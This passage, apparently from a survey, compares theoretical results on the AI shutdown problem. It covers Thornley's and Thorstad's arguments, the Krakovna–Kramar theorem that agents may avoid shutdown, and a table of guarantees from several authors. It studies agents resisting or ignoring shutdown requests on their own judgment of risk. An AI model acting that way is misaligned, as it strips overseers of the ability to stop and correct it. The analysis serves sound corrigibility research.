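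Thornley's agent compares a future in which the shutdown button is pressed with one in which it isn't, but nobody has asked the agent to shut down. Thorstad points out that a request to shut down also gives the agent information. Suppose carrying on is worth 100 more than shutting down, apart from a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would lose 1,000,000. The risk lowers the value of carrying on by 1, so the agent prefers to continue. If an urgent request raises its estimate of the risk to one in a thousand, the expected loss is 1,000 and the agent prefers to shut down. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also object to ignoring a request, which would violate Thornley's assumption that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

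Thorstad makes a related objection to a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. Krakovna and Kramar consider all the reward functions that would have led an agent to behave perfectly in training. They show that in some new situations, the agent would do better under most of these functions by avoiding shutdown. The theorem assumes that every such function is equally likely. Thorstad replies that trained systems apply what they have learned to new cases, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

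These are good reasons to doubt that resistance is inevitable, but they depend on the agent's values and beliefs. If the agent places no value on avoiding the catastrophe, a warning about it will not change what the agent does. The narrower requirement is also harder to build into a machine, because it requires a judgment about whether a catastrophe is coming. If the agent makes that judgment, it may misjudge the danger and so ignore a request when people most need the button.

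The table compares the results, including whether each one covers an attacker who can alter the agent.

| Result | Guarantee | Main condition | Covers an attacker who can alter the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtman, counterfactual planning | No direct incentive to prevent a press; no formal theorem | The agent plans in a world where the press has no effect on it | No; nothing in the model can change the reward function |
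| Carey and Everitt | People do not lose on average | An obedient agent, a vigilant human and a harmless shutdown | No; an altered agent may not obey |
| Thornley's proposal | No preference for a longer or shorter life | The agent never ranks lives of different lengths | No |
| Nayebi, one round | The agent waits, tells the truth and keeps its impact low | Large gaps between the weights, and small errors in every history | No |
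| Nayebi, many rounds | A limit on the probability of a violation | A discount factor below about 1/11, or capped rewards | No |
| Nayebi, fixed number of steps | A check that catches frequent violations | An accurate simulator, and no violation delayed until after the check | Yes, for those steps; no check works for all agents without a time limit |
| Hudson | The agent accepts official updates and otherwise performs as before | Refusing an update is free, and the original goal is "basic" | Partly; the agent has a reason to block unofficial changes, but may fail |
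| Thorstad | None; narrows the requirement to catastrophic cases | Someone can recognise those cases | Not addressed |
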